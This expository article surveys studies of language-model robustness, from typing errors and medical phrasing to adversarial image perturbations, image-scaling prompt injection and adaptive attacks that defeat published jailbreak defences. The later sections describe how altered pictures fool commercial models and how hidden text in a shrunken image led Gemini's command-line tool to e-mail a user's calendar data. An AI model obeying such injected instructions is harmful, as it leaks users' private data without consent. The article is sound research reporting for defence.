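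The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words spoken. It gives every error the same weight. If a speaker says "the drug is not safe", the transcripts "the drug is now safe" and "the drug not safe" both have an error rate of 20%, but only the first reverses the meaning.

Accents also differ from background noise in that their errors tend to repeat. If a passing car drowns out a word, repeating the sentence will probably help. An accent affects every repetition in much the same way, so a speech recognizer can produce the same wrong word for each recording, and a vote over the recordings would then select that word.

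### Typing errors in exam questions

For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. In the standard setting for typing errors, each word has a 50% chance of being a target, and equations stay intact. These are the average accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Clean questions | With typing errors | Loss in points |
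|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

Changes that people would ignore sometimes did more harm than typing errors. Runs of extra spaces, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points. Putting five quotation marks before and after the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. The paper's headline figure of a drop of about 21% seems to come from this quotation-mark result, not from typing errors.

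An accuracy of 21.9% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The scoring program accepted only an answer letter inside a special tag, so the quotation marks may have disrupted the format of the model's answers as well as its understanding of the questions.

The researchers also separated difficult questions from sensitivity to wording. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance over all questions and versions splits into two parts:

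Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. The variance between the two questions is 0.0625, and the average variance within them is 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. In the actual tests, it accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each version ran only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as sensitivity to wording.

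Comparisons between models suffer too. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

### Milder errors in French

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, made much lighter changes to French text. Their benchmark has 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task, each with an original version, a lightly changed version and a more heavily changed one. The changes are missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") or typing errors that replace one letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. Even the heavier version changes only about 10% of the words, or 5% for missing apostrophes.

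Six open models answered 3,360 of these questions. The heavier version of the typing errors caused the largest losses, ranging from 0.89 points for Qwen3-32B to 4.02 points for Qwen3-8B. Across all three kinds of change, the models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the loss was statistically significant only for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

The losses behind these averages varied by task. Typing errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8.1 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but by only 1.3 points on reading comprehension. Each figure is based on 160 questions, so the 8.1-point loss is a net increase of only 13 wrong answers. Still, a smaller loss on reading comprehension makes sense, because a passage often repeats its clues, while the relation between two sentences can depend on one word.

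A small perturbation can change a model's answer even when it leaves the numbers in the question intact. One mathematics question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B correctly chose 300 when some words were missing their accents, but chose a wrong option when one more word lost its accent.

### Short requests to a voice assistant

Models tolerate fewer errors in short inputs. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models on 500 requests from a voice-assistant dataset with an average request length of about seven words. Each model had to choose the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, from a list of 60.

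Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points. Accuracy on clean text didn't predict the size of the drop. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 62.4% and lost 1.3.

Both ends of this range are uncertain. The team generated the errors only once, and 1.3 points is six or seven requests out of 500. The model that lost 25.9 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the test stopped every model after 20 tokens. A smaller model of the same type scored zero even on clean requests because it reached the limit before answering, so the limit may account for part of the larger model's loss.

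Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Converting the requests to lower case did not change the score of any of the 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

### Why the losses differ so much

| Study | Words with typing errors | Task | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | about half | multiple-choice exams | 4.3–9.3 |
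| Yu and colleagues | about 10% | seven French tasks with 2–5 options | 0.9–4.0 |
| Ganesh and colleagues | not stated | short requests with 60 possible intents | 1.3–25.9 |

How easily the intended output can be recovered depends on both the error rate and the redundancy of the text. If each word independently has a 50% chance of damage, a one-word clue that appears once stays intact 50% of the time, while one that appears in three places stays intact in at least one of them 87.5% of the time. If the chance of damage is 10%, these probabilities rise to 90% and 99.9%.

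The choice of typing errors also matters, and a single figure for "typing errors" does not show which kinds were tested or how often they occurred. Yu and colleagues left out some of the errors that are hardest to notice, those that turn a word into another common French word. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) separates the kind of error from its frequency by applying wrong, doubled and missing letters to 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in a question.

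The studies also scored answers differently. In the French study, a program compared the probabilities of the permitted answer letters, so every answer was valid. Ganesh and colleagues required the model to write the name of the intent exactly, so a model could identify the right intent and still fail by writing a slightly different name.

The scoring method can create much of a perturbation's measured effect. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of each of 900 questions. When the models had to answer with a single token, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 59.1% to 45.9%, and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. When they could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

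### What larger models fix

Within each of the two model families in the French study, larger models lost less accuracy. The loss in the heavier version fell from 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B to 0.7 for Qwen3-32B. Size helped less on *Brittlebench*, where typing errors were much more frequent. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but lost only about a fifth less accuracy.

GPT-5 lost as many points as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It ran with minimal reasoning in the test, so it may do better in normal use. However, writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but reduced its average loss across three kinds of word-level change only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

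Larger models' probabilities also don't necessarily stay accurate when the input changes. Yu and colleagues measured the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the right answer. The changes raised this average by 0.023 for Qwen3-32B and 0.018 for Qwen3-14B, although the larger model lost only about half as many points of accuracy. A system that uses these probabilities to decide when to decline to answer can therefore decide less well even if its answers hardly change.

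### How a corrupted token spreads through the layers

A misspelt word often splits into different tokens from the correct one, which can also shift the position of every later token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced the effects through GPT-2, a small, old language model, and ran some of the tests on larger versions and on two small Qwen2.5 models.

GPT-2's average loss per token (−ln p) was 3.9 on clean text, equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens. With typing errors in 5% of characters, the loss rose to 5.9, or about 370 tokens. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms raised it only to 4.2, or about 67 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference between typing errors and synonyms, because errors in 5% of characters damage about a quarter of six-letter words.

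The team then compared the values inside each layer for clean and changed text. Similarity was lowest after typing errors and random characters, and relatively high after shuffling tokens within part of the text. But the method compares values position by position, so a misspelling that adds a token can lower the similarity even where the layers represent the same words. The low similarity after typing errors is therefore weak evidence of how far the damage spreads.

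A more direct test replaces the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its output for the clean text. The recovery is

(changed score − patched score) / (changed score − clean score).

For example, if corruption raises the average of −ln p from 4 to 8 and the replacement lowers it to 7.6, the head recovers 10% of the increase. Recovery was highest for heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to, with a rank correlation of 0.74 when random tokens replaced some of the originals and 0.60 when tokens changed places.

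The correlation fits the idea that some heads carry a corrupted token forward by copying it, but Chan and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove this. They also couldn't run the test on typing errors, because the test requires both texts to have the same number of tokens. Choosing replacement tokens with the gradient instead of at random did more damage in all six models.

Shimgekar and colleagues examined the internal computations of three other small models. Added words strengthened the parts of the computation that vary with wording and weakened those that the team associates with core reasoning. The team links this shift to the loss of accuracy, but the link has direct support in only one model, Gemma-2-2B, which lost accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant loss, and the accuracy tests didn't include Qwen3-1.7B.

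### Patient messages and treatment advice

Natural variation can do more harm when a model recommends medical treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested models on realistic patient texts with non-clinical changes, which included typing errors, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language. Zewe reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that these changes made the models' treatment recommendations less accurate. Gourabathina and colleagues also examined how the effects differed between gender groups.

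Extra white space in a patient's message should never change an AI system's medical advice, but it's less clear whether uncertain language should. "I've had chest pain since this morning" and "I think I might have had some chest pain, but I'm not sure" could lead a careful doctor to ask different questions. A changed recommendation is an error only if the right recommendation stayed the same, and checking that requires a medical reference answer for the changed message.

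*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 clinical texts, with three treatment questions about each, for comparing the decisions of people and models. Its designers removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer before they swapped or deleted a patient's gender, because gender could affect the right answer in those cases. They told the model rewriting the texts to change nothing else. Making a text sound more unsure without changing its medical content is harder, since doubt about a symptom is itself information.

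### Spelling correction

Yu and colleagues tested LanguageTool, an automatic spelling and grammar checker, as a remedy. They accepted its first suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table gives accuracy over all three kinds of change in the heavier version.

| Model | Original | Changed | Corrected | Share of the loss recovered |
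|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | 72.17% | 73.10% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | 77.08% | 77.86% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | 79.97% | 80.30% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | 61.07% | 61.70% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | 74.70% | 74.91% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | 78.04% | 78.27% | 37% |

Correction recovered between a fifth and three-fifths of a small loss. The conditions favoured correction because the permitted corrections matched the kinds of error in the test. With fewer errors in the text, correction slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B, from 75.68% to 75.54%.

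A spelling checker can also introduce errors into correct text. Petot is a rare French surname, and Petit is a common one. Because o and i are adjacent on the keyboard, the rules above would permit changing Petot to Petit. A system that looks up patient records could then open the wrong file. The study measures accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, which would rarely expose such a mistake.

Product codes have even less redundancy than names. If 4417 and 4471 are both valid, no checker can tell from the code alone which one the user meant. A check digit computed from the other digits, like the one at the end of an ISBN, can at least reveal a single wrong digit, but the designer has to add it before the user types the code.

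In programming tasks, models can make the opposite mistake and preserve an error they should have repaired. When Romanou and colleagues inserted spaces into words in these tasks, models copied the broken words into their code. One wrote "numbe r" instead of the variable "number", so the program couldn't run. Accuracy collapsed almost completely, even though the intended logic was often still visible.

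### Training on noise and asking the user

Training on noisy data can help a great deal when the noise in deployment matches the noise in training, as in the smoothing experiments described earlier. Those experiments used Gaussian noise, so they provide no evidence that training on Gaussian noise would help with fog, accents or typing errors.

Asking users to confirm corrections would keep a system from wrongly changing a name such as Petot, but constant questions would be tiresome. The system could ask only when its two most probable answers are close in probability. In the French study, most of the answers that went from right to wrong were ones where the top two probabilities had been close before the input was perturbed.

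The threshold for asking would need testing on imperfect text. When Qwen3-14B assigned its answer a probability of 40% to 50%, it was right 51% of the time on original questions but 34% of the time on the more heavily changed ones. Rescaling the probabilities on clean examples reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy in all six models but did not change their answers.

Confirming the wording of a question can't correct mistakes that the wording didn't cause. Qwen3-8B got 27.8% of the heavily changed French questions wrong, but it also got 26.0% of the originals wrong.

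## Adversarial perturbations of deployed systems

Typing errors lower most language models' accuracy by a few points. Deliberately chosen changes can do much more damage, and commercial AI systems routinely accept pictures, web pages and documents from strangers. Researchers have altered such inputs to make these systems misidentify people, edit images they should refuse to edit, and send out private data.

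### Altered photographs and commercial models

The photograph of Roaccutane comes from a larger set of tests in which Zhang and colleagues tried altered pictures on Grok 4.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on image generators from some of the same companies. They usually limited the alterations to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

| What counted as a success | Altered pictures | Models | Success rate |
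|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls a historical event fake | 8, with five queries each | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| The model names the person the attacker chose | 90 | 4 | 22.2–54.4% |
| The model fails to name the person shown | the same 90 | 4 | 84.4–95.6% |
| An image generator edits an explicit picture | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |
| An image generator edits a picture of a public figure | 100 | 1 | 86% |

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% across six models covers only the tests of identity and content filters, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6. That model's rate of 37.5% comes from the historical photographs test and is the lowest in that test.

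Recovery requires the right name, so the third row matters more here than the second. Depending on the model, the systems still named the person shown for only 4 to 14 of the 90 altered portraits. The identity test left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because they refuse to name people in photographs, but they didn't refuse consistently. When the team altered a screenshot of a newspaper article about the death of actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Elon Musk in every attempt, although the headline gave the actor's name.

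The content filters also failed. All three image generators refused to edit any of the ten original explicit pictures, and two commercial detection services flagged them. After the alteration, both services classified the pictures as neutral.

The result for historical photographs is harder to interpret. The team altered pictures of eight well-documented events, including the first Moon landing, to match the words "fake news", and then asked models whether the events were real. But the altered pictures contained signs of manipulation, which models can notice. In another test, three models mistook a portrait and its altered version for two different people, but correctly identified the altered one by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be reactions to the noise. Repeating the test with pictures altered towards a neutral target would show how many.

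Whether the decoder or the assumed bound on the alteration failed depends on the limit a guarantee would have used. A guarantee at 8/255 would have covered most of these pictures, and people could still recognise what they showed, so the decoder was at fault. The usual limit for larger photographs is only 4/255, which most of the alterations exceeded. In the identity test, hardly any alteration of 4/255 led a model to the chosen name. In a shopping test, however, alterations of 4/255 made most of the six models recommend a Samsung watch over the Apple Watch that all six had preferred before. The alteration to the Roaccutane photograph, at 32/255, exceeded both limits.

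Text in a picture can provide redundancy. When the team altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, the attack failed against every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but a model asked what the article said could still read the headline and identify the right person. The team chose its pictures and targets by hand, and an attentive viewer can see some of the alterations, so the success rates don't apply to arbitrary pairs of images.

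### A right answer to the wrong picture

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to give honest answers. This training doesn't help when the model has mistaken one picture for another. Suppose a model works in two stages,

f(x) = π(e(x)),

where e turns the picture into an internal representation and π chooses the response. If an attacker finds an x' with e(x') = e(t), where t is a picture of something else, then f(x') = f(t) for every possible π. A model that mistakes Roaccutane for a pregnancy supplement will call it safe, because that is the right answer for the supplement. Training π to warn about the altered photograph would make it warn about the supplement as well. The decoder fails in e, before the trained response begins.

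The two representations are only approximately equal, so some information about the original survives. The image generators, for instance, usually drew the person in the original photograph, even though the content check had let the request through. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the check relies on the representation while the generator follows the visible content. A developer could train a model to use these remaining differences, but it would be a detector, and an attacker could adapt to it.

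Attacks on perception also have limits. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can replace the picture the model receives with any other, while the user still sees the original. Even this attacker couldn't make a model with access to current news announce that a living celebrity had died today, because no picture makes that an honest answer. Searching by image offers less protection, since an altered photograph of Donald Trump made Google's reverse image search return results about Elon Musk.

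Longer answers can expose the mistake. Grok 4.2 wrongly called Tylenol, a common painkiller, unsafe in pregnancy after the team altered a picture of the box to make the model identify it as Roaccutane. But its explanation mentioned Roaccutane, which would alert a careful reader. A one-sentence answer gave no such clue. The team also suggests cryptographic checks that tie a photograph to the camera that took it, which could reveal tampering without improving the model's vision.

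### Why alterations transfer between models

Zhang and colleagues computed their alterations on CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to match pictures with captions. To see what the alterations contain, they started from a random image and adjusted it to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result showed fragments of the words and a faint figure resembling Musk. An alteration that contains features of the target should also affect other models that recognise that target.

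If this explanation is right, attacks should transfer to any model that represents pictures similarly enough to CLIP. The explanation fits the results, but one example of a visible figure is weak evidence that the same thing happens in every successful attack.

Pictures that carry hidden commands seem to transfer less well between models. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which image-based jailbreaks and prompt injections worked unreliably on models other than those used to make them. Lukas Aichberger, lead author of a study on hidden commands for AI agents, told Scientific American that his team needed access to the language model inside the agent. Agents built on open-source models are therefore the most exposed to this kind of attack.

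For misrecognition, keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection because the attacker can use a public model as a substitute, which is not possible with a secret cryptographic key. Secrecy still seems to force the attacker to make larger changes. At 4/255, attempts to produce a chosen identity almost never succeeded, while attacks on classifiers whose parameters the attacker knows often succeed at that size. The tasks differ, though, and making a model give any wrong label is easier than making it give a chosen one.

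Repeated attempts weaken the protection further, just as they weaken a detector. If a defence stops 95% of altered pictures and the attempts are independent, an attacker who prepares 45 pictures has a 90% chance that at least one works. The actual chance may be lower, because a defence that stops one picture may stop similar ones too.

On 3 February 2026, the team reported its findings to xAI, which operates Grok on the social network X. The team offered to wait two months before publishing, but says it received no response.

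### When resizing changes the picture

A guarantee for a model applies to the input the model receives. A system may shrink, crop or compress an uploaded picture first, so the user sees x' but the model receives r(x'), where r is this processing. A certificate for r(x') can show that the model's output is stable around the processed picture, but not that the processed picture still means the same as the uploaded one. For example, cropping a photograph of two medicine boxes to a square may remove one of the boxes even when there is no attacker.

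Shrinking an image can also amplify a perturbation. Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted sum of pixels in the original. If the weights are all positive and add up to 1, no pixel can change by more than the largest change in the upload. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, also uses negative weights. In one common version, the weights halfway between pixels along a line are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, or about 1.56 in two dimensions. A change of 8/255 in the upload can then become 12.5/255 in the model's input, which a guarantee for changes up to 8/255 does not cover.

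The number of changed pixels is even less reliable. Suppose a system reduces a picture from 1,792 × 1,792 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 64. The model receives only 1.6% of the original pixels, so changing only those pixels can replace its entire input.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after an AI product shrinks them. The attack worked on Google Assistant, the AI product Genspark, and several interfaces to Google's Gemini, including its website and command-line tool. In one demonstration, the command-line tool followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's calendar data to an outside e-mail address. It could do this because a connected service's default settings approved every action without asking the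 user.

The user had judged the large picture, but the model received a shrunken copy, which it read correctly. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is that text in a picture shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action unless the user confirms it.

Neither that post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a statement from Google. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes general protections for Gemini, including not displaying images from external addresses and checking links for signs of danger. These protections block some ways of sending data out of a conversation, but the demonstrated attack sent the data by e-mail through the connected service.

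The later paper *Chameleon* (2025) reports that an adaptive scaling attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much a picture must be shrunk for the attack to work. They generated 300 pictures with hidden text and tested four commercial models on them, counting a success when the model didn't report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did after shrinking.

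| Width and height after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The hidden text therefore rarely appeared except under extreme shrinking, which the team chose as a stress test. Trail of Bits matched its pictures to each product's resizing method, which may explain why they worked in ordinary use.

An agent can read a hidden instruction without following it. On simulated web pages, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in 4.00% (12 of 300), compared with 7 of 300 in the baseline condition. The difference from baseline is small, and the study tested only two agents.

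JPEG compression and four other simple treatments had almost no effect on the attack. A more successful defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size picture with nine shrunken versions and rejects the picture if text appears consistently only in the small ones. On 70 attacked pictures, it lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker adapted to it once, it still lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new pictures.

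ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but its true rejection rate for such pictures could still be as high as about 4%. The success rates also depend heavily on scoring. With a stricter judge, the first pair of figures was 15.7% and 5.7%.

### Inserted instructions

A small perturbation makes a model misread its input. An inserted instruction can work even if the model reads every word correctly, because the model treats a stranger's text as a command. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction into something the user asks the system to process, such as a web page, and the intended output is the answer to the user's own request. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the designer's rules define the intended output.

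Edit distance suits typing errors but works poorly for instructions inserted by an attacker. A web page can contain thousands of words, so a limit of a few edits excludes most realistic attacks. Edit distance is also a poor measure of an attack's effect, because a short instruction can do as much as a long one. Counting corrupted documents makes more sense, because a system that reads each document separately and takes a vote can tolerate a few corrupted ones, whatever they contain.

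Training a model to follow only the user's instructions at least addresses the right fault, but good results on known attacks don't show that a defence will stop new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against two defences that emphasise the user's request, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

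The premise about the decoder was wrong, and the original tests did not reveal this because their attacks did not account for the defence. Carlini and others had found the same mistake in earlier defences for image classifiers. Automated search usually beats human attackers on images, but skilled people often do better than automated methods against language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

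The team deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Its results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing power an ordinary attacker would need. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Critics have long doubted that real attackers would use barely visible perturbations, because few attackers need their changes to be invisible and a sticker or an unusual picture may fool a model just as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite several people who have raised it, including Florian Tramèr, a member of their team.

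Attackers can also put plain text in a picture instead of computing a perturbation. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) reports that this takes little computing power and has advantages over gradient-based perturbations on large models. The successful attack on a user's calendar also relied on written instructions, along with loose permissions.

Zhang and colleagues reply that invisibility matters when people trust a model's judgement of a picture they can also see. A sticker over the name on a medicine box would make a user suspicious, but a faint pattern gives little reason to doubt the model's answer. A dishonest seller also benefits, because a product photograph that looks ordinary is hard to identify later as fraud.

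This is a convincing reason why some attackers would prefer small changes, but it isn't evidence that they already use them. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks outside the laboratory as a possibility. A company deciding what to fix first would probably reduce more risk by requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, which limits the damage from both crude and subtle attacks. Confirmation wouldn't protect someone who only asks whether a medicine is safe, because the harm comes from the answer itself.
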